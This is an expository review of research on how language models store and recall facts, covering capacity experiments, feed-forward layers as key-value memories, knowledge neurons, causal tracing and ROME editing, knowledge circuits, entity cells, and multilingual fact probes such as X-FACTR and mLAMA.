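Capacity experiments measure how many facts a model can store by training it to memorize as many as possible. Heinzerling and Inui (2020) made sentences from Wikidata triples and trained models to fill in the objects. They tested the models on the same sentences, since the aim was to measure memorization. A transformer with 125 million weights, about the size of BERT-base, memorized 1 million facts with 95% accuracy, or 5 million with 79%.

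With 80% accuracy as the threshold, a model with 55 million weights could hold 1 million facts, and one with 160 million could hold 7 million. Capacity grew roughly linearly between these sizes. Heinzerling and Inui concluded that models with tens or hundreds of billions of weights might store much or all of Wikidata.

They also compared ways of representing the millions of entities that have no token of their own. When the model had to write out names, it memorized 10 million facts about 6 million entities with 90% accuracy. It missed most of the names that were both very long and rare. Giving each entity its own vocabulary entry worked better for 1 million entities, with 97% of 5 million facts memorized, but was too slow for 6 million.

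Later studies measure capacity in bits, because facts differ in how much information they contain. Picking one city out of 1,024 equally likely ones takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, while picking one of two equally likely answers takes one bit. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes the main estimates as 2 to 4 bits per weight, and uses the relationship between size and capacity to estimate the size of closed models from the facts they recall. This method works only if the models store and recall facts similarly well.

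Models store more information per weight when they see each fact more often in training. According to Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, later work by Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only 1 bit after 100. Basareh and colleagues looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorize a full set of up to 49,920 random triples. They allowed up to 40,000 exposures and searched extensively for the best training settings. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

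The logarithmic growth applies to the width of the network. The table that holds a vector for each entity also grew with the number of facts, and the researchers count it separately, so the total number of weights did not grow logarithmically. Their largest dataset is tiny compared with Wikidata. If the result held for large models, earlier estimates would be far too low. The safest reading is that measured capacities depend heavily on training and are lower bounds on what a network could hold.

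A network can know far less than its true capacity allows. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could store 16 billion bits, or 1.6 billion facts of 10 bits each, ignoring the space needed to store the names. Llama-3-8B, which is about this size, directly answered only 22.1% of the questions that Gekhman and colleagues asked it.

Such a difference can have several causes. An ordinary model uses its weights for grammar, code and everything else in its training text, and a rare fact may appear in that text only a few times. A model can also memorize a fact in a form that a question doesn't retrieve. Heinzerling and Inui saw this on a small scale when they tested their models on memorized facts using new wordings. Very similar wordings worked immediately, but less similar ones worked only after the models had trained on 5 to 100 examples of the new wording.

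## Where in the network is a fact stored?

Capacity experiments estimate how many facts a network's weights can hold, but they don't show which weights hold a particular fact. Researchers looking for individual facts have concentrated on the feed-forward layers, which make up about two thirds of a transformer's weights. There is good evidence that these layers help a model recall facts, but it is much less clear that a fact such as Dante's birthplace is stored in a few identifiable units.

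### Feed-forward layers as memories

The comparison with a memory comes mainly from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020). They call the vector that each unit compares with the hidden state x its key, and the vector that the layer adds in response its value. With the keys as the rows of a matrix K and the values as the rows of V, the layer's output, apart from a constant term, is

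FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here f is the non-linear function that sets how active each unit is. A feed-forward layer adds up the values of all the keys that match to some degree, whereas a database returns only the entry that matches a query. The layer typically has four times as many keys as there are numbers in x, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

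Geva, Schuster and colleagues studied a 16-layer generative model with 4,096 keys per layer. For each of 160 random keys, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most. Graduate students looked for patterns in those passages and found at least one for every key. One key in the first layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to passages about television shows. In general, keys in the lower layers matched particular words and keys in the upper layers matched topics.

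The researchers then used the matrix that produces the model's final scores to convert each value into a ranking of tokens. They checked whether the top token matched the next word in the passage that most activated the corresponding key. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, but the share of matches rose to 3.5% in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. Some keys and values therefore work together as a memory would, with the key matching a context and the value promoting the word that tends to follow it.

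However, these are patterns in text, and the study did not test facts about entities. A key that responds to television shows in general is not enough to identify which network broadcast a particular show. The layers also seldom worked like a lookup of a single entry. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's keys, and in at least 68% of cases, the top token for the layer's whole output was not the top token for any single value.

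### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) searched BERT-base for feed-forward units tied to single facts. BERT-base has 12 layers with 3,072 such units each, or 36,864 in total. The researchers used cloze prompts from ParaRel, the collection of paraphrased templates, so each fact came with about nine prompts. For every prompt, they gave each unit at the position of the blank an attribution score:

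Attr(w) = w̄ · ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

Here w̄ is the unit's normal activity for that prompt, and P(αw̄) is the probability of the right answer when the experimenter sets the activity to a fraction α of w̄. The method, called integrated gradients, adds up how strongly this probability depends on the unit's activity as the activity rises from zero to normal. If only this unit changes, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), which is how much the probability of the right answer would fall if the experimenter switched the unit off.

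A unit can score highly for reasons unrelated to the fact, such as the grammar of one prompt. To remove these units, Dai and colleagues first kept the units that scored at least 20% of the highest score for a prompt. They then kept only those that passed this test for a minimum share of the fact's prompts, initially 70%. For each relation, they adjusted this share until facts had two to five units on average. The procedure therefore partly determines the number of knowledge neurons, so the small number doesn't show that BERT needs only a few units for each fact.

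| | Attribution score | Activity alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the right answer's probability, neurons off | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the right answer's probability, activity doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

*Averages for BERT-base. The second column is a baseline that picks the most active units and applies the same filter.*

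The changes in probability are relative, so a right answer with a probability of 50% would fall to about 35% with the neurons switched off. The baseline shows that high activity alone doesn't identify influential neurons. But the attribution score already measures how much the answer depends on a neuron, so switching off the highest-scoring ones should lower the right answer's probability. The more informative result is that about 70% of the probability remained, so most of what led BERT to the answer either was elsewhere in the network or had a substitute. Facts with the same relation also shared about 30% of their neurons, and those neurons probably have more to do with the relation than with a particular entity.

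Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on text from the web. Their average activity was 0.485 for passages that mentioned both subject and object, with the object hidden, and 0.019 for passages chosen only for mentioning the subject, with a random word hidden. Part of this difference could come from the kind of word hidden, because it was always an entity in the first set but not in the second. Some individual examples avoid this problem. The neurons for the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital were most active for sentences that stated this fact, and much less active for sentences that named both places without stating it.

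In a last experiment, they tried to change facts by editing the neurons' value vectors, subtracting the word vector of the old object and adding eight times the word vector of a new one. The new object became BERT's top answer for 34.4% of the facts, compared with none when they edited random neurons. This shows that the neurons are a good place to influence the answer. It is weaker evidence that the neurons stored the old answer, because most of them are in the top layers, where any active unit with a suitable value vector could promote a new word.

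### Tracing one fact through a model

Knowledge neurons are units at the blank, where the model produces its answer. In a generative model, the subject usually comes several tokens earlier, so the model might retrieve the fact there and pass it on. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tested this with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", they run the model three times:

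1. In the clean run, the model answers Seattle, and the experimenter saves all its hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the input vectors of "Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter replaces one hidden state with its saved copy and lets the model continue.

The effect of a state is the probability it restores:

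indirect effect = P(Seattle | noise, one state restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

For this prompt, the generative model GPT-J gave Seattle a probability of 92.3% without noise and 0.1% with it. If restoring a state raised the probability to 50.1%, that state's indirect effect would be 50 percentage points out of a possible 92.2. Repeating the third run for each token and layer produces a map of these effects.

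Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. The noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 points on average. Restoring a single state at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only feed-forward outputs at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. The effect peaked again in the last layers at the end of the prompt, where attention mattered more. This second peak is less surprising, since the model is about to produce its answer there.

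A restored state may carry the fact itself or only something that later layers need to retrieve it. To tell which, the researchers restored a state but kept the later feed-forward outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had little effect, but restoring states in higher layers still worked. This is good evidence that the middle feed-forward layers add something essential at the subject's last token, and that states in higher layers already contain it.

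Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers take in a representation of the subject and output its properties, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They tested the idea with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats the second matrix W of a feed-forward layer as a store of key–value pairs with Wk ≈ v. To insert a new fact, ROME changes the matrix to

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

The key k\* is the layer's average internal activity at the last token of the subject's name. An optimizer finds a value v\* that makes the model output the new object. The vector Λ is proportional to the error v\* − Wk\*, and C summarizes the layer's other keys so that the edit affects them as little as possible.

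On 10,000 test questions, GPT-2 XL gave the intended answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% after editing with ROME. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so a high success rate by itself is weak evidence about where facts are stored. On CounterFact, a harder set of false statements, ROME was better than the other methods at making an edit hold across new wordings without affecting other subjects.

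More recent models show a similar pattern, but attention contributes more in some than in others. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, some of them diffusion models, which write text by gradually filling in hidden tokens. All four had an early peak at the subject's last token that came mainly from feed-forward layers, though it was weaker in the diffusion models. In Qwen, a generative model, attention in the early layers also contributed, but less than the feed-forward layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that attention matters more than feed-forward layers in Qwen-type models, while early feed-forward layers matter most in GPT-type ones. The two studies differ on which part dominates in Qwen, so the result for GPT-2 XL may not hold for every transformer.

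### Recall in three steps

Causal tracing shows which states matter but not what they contain. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tried to follow the whole process of recall in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using prompts that the models completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They describe three steps.

In the first step, the early layers enrich the subject by adding many of its attributes to the hidden state at the last token of its name. The prompt doesn't ask for most of these attributes. For "Iron Man", the tokens that GPT-2 XL's hidden state pointed to included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The researchers took the top 50 tokens for each state and measured the share that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, ignoring common words. This share rose to almost 50% in the later layers.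 It was only 4.1% for the average of the input vectors of the name's tokens, so the layers must add most of the information. Switching off ten early feed-forward layers reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

In the second step, information about the relation reaches the last token of the prompt. The researchers found this by preventing the last token from attending to some earlier tokens, over a window of neighboring layers. Blocking the tokens outside the subject's name lowered the answer's probability by at most 35–45%. Blocking the subject's tokens lowered it by up to 60%, but this effect peaked in later layers. The last token therefore seems to receive information about "is owned by" before it receives information about Beats Music.

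In the third step, attention extracts the requested attribute from the enriched subject. For 68.2% of the prompts, the top token for attention's output in at least one layer was the model's final answer, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. Attention seems to do more than copy the top attribute, because the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state.

Some attention heads also link subjects to answers in their own weights. When attention extracted the answer, a head's weights connected a token of the subject's name to that answer in about 30% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J. These links were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2 XL, so Geva and colleagues conclude that attention stores some associations too. However, a link from part of a name to an answer could reflect the kind of guess that LAMA-UHN was designed to exclude.

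Their test set for GPT-2 XL appears to be the one in which Saynova and colleagues judged that about 42% of the right answers probably relied on shortcuts, so the three steps may describe a mixture of recall and guessing. This matters less for the first step, because it concerns many attributes of the subject at once and doesn't depend on one right answer.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For many of these facts, the tracing effect was strongest in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside layers 4–9, which ROME and a related method normally edit. For each fact, the researchers edited one layer at a time and measured how much each edit raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the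 largest possible increase.

At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

One weakness of this test is that ROME worked at almost every layer, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. Its average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Success varied more in these experiments, and the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points, so the conclusion doesn't depend on ROME's high success rate.

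An edit can work in a layer that apparently doesn't hold the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest this is because many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. Since every layer adds to the same hidden state, a strong enough addition in one layer could override what several others contribute. This explanation fits an earlier conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store any fact.

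The result mainly weakens the argument from editing. If an edit can insert a new answer in almost any layer, its success is poor evidence of where the old answer was stored. This applies to both ROME and the editing of knowledge neurons. The tracing results don't depend on editing, and Hase and colleagues still consider them informative about which hidden states carry a fact. They tested two models with short English prompts, and the larger model had 6 billion parameters.

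### Facts or word patterns?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) question whether the neurons found by Dai and colleagues have much to do with facts in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They applied the same search to a rule of grammar, the agreement between words like "this" or "these" and the noun that follows. In BERT, they found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural. The plural neuron appeared for every pair of words with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron appeared for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% of pairs with "that". Both were in the top layers, like the neurons for facts.

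Switching off the plural neuron made plural words such as "these" and "several" less likely. It had the same effect on "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun but more common with plural ones. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron reflects how often words occur together, and propose that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

These edits shifted BERT's probabilities but changed its preferred answer in at most 5.2% of cases on the grammar tests. An earlier evaluation of the same method on facts found success rates between 1.66% and 47.86%, depending on the model and dataset.

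ROME changed the answer to the edited prompt far more reliably, but the edit often changed few answers to related prompts. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain.

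The grammar experiment is good evidence that the search for knowledge neurons isn't specific to facts, but feed-forward layers could still store facts as well as grammar. The failure with Ottawa is also less damaging than it looks, because unedited models have a similar weakness. Calderon and colleagues found that even GPT-5 recalls facts less often when a question gives the object and asks for the subject. A model may store the two directions separately, in which case an edit to one would probably not change the other.

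Part of the disagreement is about what "knowledge" means. Niu and colleagues expect knowledge to hold across synonyms and reversed sentences, which is close to the philosophical requirement that beliefs cohere. An association that works for "toothache" but not for "tooth pain" fails that standard, but the model has still stored it, and it affects what the model writes.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) raises a different objection, that knowledge neurons direct the flow of information without containing facts. It applied the same attribution method to one layer of 3,072 units, using 20 prompts. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 units for each prompt belonged to the same group of 27, where chance would give 0.18. Eight of the 27 appeared for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, although the answers were as different as Paris and Jupiter. Switching off the top 20 units raised the right answer's probability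 by 8.0 percentage points on average. These results conflict with those of Dai and colleagues, who found that neurons for different relations hardly overlapped and that removing them lowered the probability. The new study covers too few prompts and layers to settle the matter, but a unit can strongly influence an answer without storing it.

### Circuits and alternative routes

If no single unit or layer holds a fact, the model may need several parts working together to produce it. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for such groups, mainly in two sizes of GPT-2. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, and remove the connections one at a time. The importance of a connection e for an object o is

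S(e) = log P(o | full graph) − log P(o | graph without e)

If the loss is below a threshold, the connection stays out. The connections that remain form the knowledge circuit.

The researchers traced the circuit that the medium-sized GPT-2 uses to complete "The official language of France is". One attention head in layer 14 drew on the relation and produced words such as "language". Another head in the same layer drew on "France", and its output already pointed to "French". The feed-forward layer in layer 17 combined these contributions, after which "French" was the top token at the end of the prompt. Later heads and layers made "French" even more likely.

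Circuits with less than 10% of the model's connections retained over 70% of its performance. When the full model ranked the right answer in its top ten, the circuits did too 73% of the time on average. On other facts with the same relations, the circuits did slightly better than the full model, at 47% against 44%, while random circuits of the same size scored zero. Results varied widely between relations. For the languages of countries, the score rose from 16% to 75%, but for the colors inside fruits it fell from 93% to 13%.

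This is reasonable evidence that recall involves both attention and feed-forward layers at many depths, but weaker evidence of where a particular fact is stored. A circuit built from some countries also worked for others, so much of the circuit must serve the relation in general rather than particular countries. And because each feed-forward layer is a single node, a circuit that includes a layer includes all of its units and any other facts they store.

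The circuits may also explain some wrong answers. When GPT-2 was asked for Malaysia's currency, it had built up support for both "Ringgit" and "Malaysian" by the middle layers, but an attention head then carried "Malaysian" to the end of the prompt. In that case the model had the information but failed to use it. Yao and colleagues suspect that edits add a new signal to a circuit and leave the stored fact in place, which would fit the finding that tracing doesn't predict where edits work.

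Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied how many layers a subject has to pass through before a model can give a fact about it. They used two more recent models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first looked for the earliest layer after which they could freeze the states at her name and still get "German", which was layer 9 in this example. They then tried to skip layers by feeding the input vectors of her name directly into a later layer, while the skipped layers contained states from the same prompt about Bill Gates. The model still answered "German" when they jumped to layer 4, but answered "English" when they jumped to layer 5. From layer 4, the next successful jump was to layer 8.

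For most facts, the shortest route that worked contained more than one layer, and these layers were often not adjacent. Most facts also had at least one longer route through deeper layers. If a model can produce a fact in several ways, switching off one part may do little damage even when that part normally contributes. This may partly explain why BERT kept about 70% of the right answer's probability without its knowledge neurons.

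Hochman and colleagues offer an explanation for the mismatch between tracing and editing. If the subject has to go through several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any of them, including one that doesn't supply the fact. They also conclude that the model stores each fact across the weights of several layers. The experiment can't show this, because by their own definition, a necessary layer may either extract part of the fact or only convert the subject's representation into a form that a later layer can use.

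### A neuron for each entity?

Against this picture of facts spread over many components, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found that single neurons can sometimes give access to much of what a model has stored about an entity. They looked for feed-forward units that respond in the same way to different prompts about one entity, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For each unit they computed

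S = (average of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

where z is the unit's activity at the end of the name, relative to its activity on general prompts. The unit with the highest score is the candidate "entity cell". In Qwen2.5-7B, they did this for 200 popular entities, and 99% of the candidates were in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

For Barack Obama, reversing the sign of the cell's activity and tripling its magnitude reduced a normalized measure of the model's recall from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Similar tests showed a selective loss for 131 of the 200 entities. The researchers then replaced the entity's name with "X" in questions that the model could normally answer and activated the cell at that position. A correct answer appeared among the top five tokens for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% when they used another entity's cell.

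That is a strong effect for one unit among many thousands, but the test was favorable because the researchers chose the best activation strength for each entity separately. The effects were weaker and less consistent in other model families, and the study covered only popular entities.

The same cell usually ranked first for misspellings of Obama's name, so its response doesn't depend on one exact string of tokens. But the published list suggests that some cells respond to part of a name. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top cell, and so do Troy and Helen of Troy. The model can distinguish the city from the football club, so other units must encode the difference.

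An entity cell is in an early layer and helps identify the subject, whereas most knowledge neurons in BERT are in the top layers and promote a particular answer. Yona and colleagues see the cells as access points to facts stored more widely in the network. Their experiments show that activating a cell can trigger the recall of several facts, but not whether those facts are stored in the cell's value vector or in the layers that respond to it.

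In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) show how one vector per entity could hold all its facts. They trained small one-layer transformers on random facts, each linking a subject to an answer through a relation such as birthplace or occupation. For each subject, the models learned an input vector that was roughly the sum of the vectors for all its answers. The feed-forward layer only selected the answer that matched the given relation. When the researchers gave the subjects new vectors for a new set of facts, the same feed-forward layer worked without retraining, which shows that it had learned how to select an answer and had not memorized the facts.

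They also prove that input vectors with 6R · log N + 1 numbers are enough. Going from 1,000 subjects to a million only doubles log N, so the vectors can stay fairly short. Every subject still needs its own vector, though, and the total number of weights is similar to that of other designs.

This is an alternative to the key–value account, which remains influential. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), for example, cites the probing and editing studies as strong evidence that feed-forward layers store facts. The toy models show that a transformer doesn't have to store facts there, but they give each subject a single token with its own vector. In an ordinary language model, a name often consists of several tokens that it shares with other names, and Geva, Bastings and colleagues found few of a subject's attributes in the input vectors of those tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that real models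 may build the combined vector in their middle layers instead. The early layers would then have to supply Dante's attributes from the tokens of his name, and the feed-forward layers there could still store them.

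## What happened when the probe was carried into other languages?

LAMA's prompts were all in English, so it could not show how well a model recalls the same facts in other languages. In Russian, the model needs a different word for Florence, and if its early layers have to assemble Dante's attributes from the tokens of his name, they start from different tokens. Two studies soon extended the probe to more languages. *X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) used templates written by hand in 23 languages. *Multilingual LAMA* (Kassner, Dufter and Schütze, 2021) used machine translation to cover 53, and its dataset became known as mLAMA.

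Both studies found that mBERT recalled far fewer facts in many languages than in English. Kassner and colleagues concluded that mBERT does not store its knowledge of entities independently of language. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they look, because a model that stored every fact only once, for all languages, could produce similar scores.

### Templates that inflect

LAMA's fixed templates work fairly well in English because English words seldom change form. In Russian, the verb in "was born" agrees with the person's gender, and the name of the city takes an ending that marks location. X-FACTR's template for this relation therefore has three forms of the verb and a case label for each slot:

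[X.Nom] [родился; X=MASC | родилась; X=FEM | родилось; X=NEUT] в [Y.Ess]

"Nom" stands for the nominative, which is the dictionary form, and "Ess" for the form that follows в ("in"). For the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya, who was born in Moscow, the software finds her gender in Wikidata, selects the feminine verb родилась ("was born"), and changes Москва (Moscow) to Москве. The model gets credit only if it produces the inflected form. When native speakers of five languages checked sample sentences, they accepted 88% on average, from 82% in Russian to 98% in Spanish.

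The facts come from T-REx, like most of LAMA's. Jiang and colleagues drew 1,000 for each of 46 relations, favoring facts that Wikipedia abstracts state often. They accepted any name that Wikidata lists for an object and allowed names longer than one token. They also kept facts whose entities had no name in some of the languages, so the number of facts varies by language, with 45,684 in English, 26,265 in Russian and 4,053 in Ilokano, a language of the Philippines.

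### Filling several blanks

If an answer is three tokens long, a masked model predicts each token from text in which the other two are also blank. Jiang and colleagues compared three ways of filling the blanks and illustrated them with the sentence "Barack Obama is a ___ ___ ___ by profession".

Independent filling predicts all three tokens at once, so none depends on the others, and the result may be "United of president". Filling from left to right lets each token depend on those already in place, which gives "United State President". Confidence-based filling starts with the model's most confident prediction. In the illustration, it places "cabinet" in the last blank, then "minister" in the first and "of" between them. The researchers also tried predicting the tokens of the finished answer again, one at a time.

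The model doesn't know how long the answer should be. The researchers therefore ran each prompt with every number of blanks from one up to five or ten, depending on the language, and kept the version with the highest value of

v(m) = log c₁ + log c₂ + … + log cₘ

where m is the number of blanks and cₖ is the probability of the token that the model chose for blank k.

| Method | English, all | One token | Several tokens | Chinese, all | One token | Several tokens |
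|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 13.6 | 22.4 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 9.6 | 2.2 |
| Left to right | 13.5 | 20.4 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| Most confident first | 13.6 | 19.5 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 6.4 |

*P@1 in percent for mBERT, without a second pass over the answer. These are averages over relations, so the figure for all facts need not lie between the other two.*

Letting the tokens in an answer depend on each other helped with long answers but hurt short ones. For "The capital of India is ___", mBERT answered "Rajasthan" with independent filling and "New Delhi" with the best method. But for "Enrique Iglesias used to communicate in ___", the best method replaced the correct "Spanish" with "his own words", because the longer phrase got a higher score. The gains outweighed the losses in Chinese, because only 210 of the 23,142 facts have a one-token object, but there was almost no overall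 difference in English.

### Recall in 23 languages

Jiang and colleagues tested mBERT and two other multilingual models, XLM and XLM-R. None reached 15% accuracy in any language, even well-resourced ones such as English and Spanish. In some languages with little text, such as Marathi and Yoruba, all three scored below 5%.

These scores are far below the 31.1% that BERT-base achieved on LAMA, mostly because of the longer answers. On X-FACTR, the English-only BERT got 31.2% of the one-token facts right and 5.9% of those with longer answers, or 17.9% overall. Choosing the length was a large part of the difficulty. When the researchers told mBERT how many tokens the answer had, its accuracy rose by a relative 75% on average across languages, but stayed below 20%.

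The amount of text in a language only partly explains the scores. With independent filling, mBERT scored 6.2% in Swahili, but 1.9% in Russian and 0.9% in Japanese, although both of those languages have far larger Wikipedias. The sets of facts differ between languages, and many Swahili answers are names in Latin letters that fit in one token.

Many of the errors had little to do with facts. Jiang and colleagues sorted several hundred mBERT predictions in English, Spanish and Greek, made with the right number of blanks. Between 22% and 25% of these predictions repeated all or part of the subject, as in "The capital of Bali is Bali". In Greek, another 27% were function words, which cannot name an entity. mBERT also gave some wrong answers for many different subjects. In Greek, it tended to answer questions about places with Athens, and in Spanish it predicted that most musicians played the flute.

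mBERT, which was trained on 104 languages, did better than the single-language models for Dutch, Spanish and Greek, and worse than those for English, Russian, Chinese and Turkish. A model that combined facts from all its languages should do better than a single-language model, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of multilingual training. The models had different training texts, and mBERT has to fit all its languages into a network about as large as each of the others.

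### Facts recalled in only one language

Of the facts that mBERT recalled correctly, it recalled about half in only one language and only 3% in more than five. The most similar pair, English and Dutch, had 34% of their correct answers in common. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the model has memorized largely different facts in each language.

That conclusion is too strong for these figures. A model can only get a fact right in a language where it was tested, and the benchmark's sizes imply that the average fact was tested in fewer than nine of the 23 languages. Accuracy was also very low, which leaves little room for overlap. If mBERT gets roughly 12% of facts right in English and 9% in Dutch, and success in one language is independent of success in the other, they should share only about 5–12% of their correct answers, depending on how one counts. The 34% overlap is much higher than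 that, but it is still not good evidence of a common store, because some facts are easy in any language. According to Jiang and colleagues, the facts that mBERT recalled in more than five languages usually had an object that was part of the subject's name.

Their main example of a fact tied to one language has the same problem. mBERT completed the English prompt "Tencent QQ is developed by ___" with "QQ", but completed the Chinese version correctly with 腾讯 (Tencent). The researchers suggest that Tencent, a Chinese company, appears more often in the Chinese training text. But the Chinese prompt begins with 腾讯QQ, so it already contains the answer. mBERT may have copied part of the product's name in both languages, "QQ" in English and 腾讯 in Chinese. LAMA-UHN, the version of LAMA that removes facts whose names reveal the answer, would have dropped this one.

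A fact may still be easiest to recall in the language that mentions it most, but this isn't a general rule. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested models on questions about Nigeria, Britain and the United States, in English and in Nigerian languages. On average, the models did worst on questions about Nigeria in Nigerian languages.

### Training on mixed-language text

Jiang and colleagues tried to connect the languages by training mBERT further on code-switched text, which mixes two languages in one sentence. They took Wikipedia sentences that mention entities from the benchmark and, in 30% of them, replaced the names with their equivalents in the other language. For example, an English sentence about Obama might give his name in Greek. For comparison, they trained another copy of mBERT on the same kind of sentences without replacing any names.

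| Further training | Greek answers accepted | Greek or English answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary sentences | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Code-switched sentences | 9.3 | 18.4 |

*P@1 in percent for mBERT with Greek prompts.*

Training on ordinary sentences alone more than doubled the score. These sentences mention entities from the test, so some of them probably state the facts it asks for. Training on code-switched sentences scored slightly lower when only Greek answers counted, and much higher when English answers counted too. Given "Category theory is part of ___" in Greek, the original mBERT answered with the Greek word for "which". After code-switched training, it answered "mathematics" in English. When answers in either language counted, code-switching beat ordinary sentences by 5.8 points in Greek, 2.9 in Russian and 1.2 in French.

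The researchers see code-switched training as a way to let mBERT retrieve facts that it could not state in the language of the prompt. The results fit that reading but don't establish that facts moved from one language to the other. Only code-switched training shows the model that a Greek sentence may contain an English name, so the model trained on ordinary Greek might have stored just as many facts but seldom given an English answer. The whole advantage in Greek came from facts whose objects take several tokens. On one-token objects, code-switching scored 30.9% and ordinary sentences 35.3%. So part of the benefit may be that English names were easier for the model to produce.

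Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) later measured the transfer of facts directly in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. They trained models from scratch on English and Arabic and inserted 2,048 invented facts, controlling how often each appeared in each language. They then estimated how much training on a fact in one language helped the model answer in the other, as a share of how much training on it in the same language helped. The share was 0.9% with ordinary training and 2.2% when they replaced random words with dictionary translations. X-FACTR used a somewhat different method, replacing only entity names and starting from an already trained model, but this result still makes it less likely that mixing vocabulary is enough to spread a fact from one language to another.

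*Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (2025) reports a more favorable result, that XLM-R gave more consistent answers across languages after further code-switched training. The two findings are compatible because consistency also counts shared wrong answers, and it can improve when a model gets better at matching names across languages, even if the model learns no facts from another language.

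### Machine translation and typed querying

To cover more languages than they could by hand, Kassner and colleagues translated LAMA's templates for T-REx and Google-RE with Google Translate and took the names of subjects and objects from Wikidata and Google's Knowledge Graph. They kept the 53 languages in which they could translate more than 20% of the facts. On average, these languages have 43% of them.

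Fixed templates can't adapt to the words that fill them. English "in" before a country corresponds to "à", "au" or "en" in French, depending on the country, but mLAMA allows one template per relation. The researchers' solution was typed querying. For each relation, they collected every object that appears in its facts into a candidate set C and made the model choose from that set:

answer = the object o in C with the highest s(o)

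s(o) = (1/l) · Σᵢ log p(mᵢ = oᵢ | tₗ)

Here l is the number of tokens in o, tₗ is the prompt with l blanks, and p(mᵢ = oᵢ | tₗ) is the probability that blank i contains the object's i-th token. "Hamburg" is a single token for mBERT, so its score is one log probability. The French "Hambourg" has two tokens, "Ham" and "bourg". If their log probabilities were −2 and −1, the score would be their average, −1.5.

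For objects of several tokens, typed querying raised the average P@1 across languages from 3% to 17%. Part of the gain comes from making the question clearer. English BERT completes "[X] was born in ___" with cities, while mBERT often gives years, which fit the sentence just as well. Typed querying also raises scores by making the question easier, since the right answer is always among the candidates and the model no longer has to predict its length.

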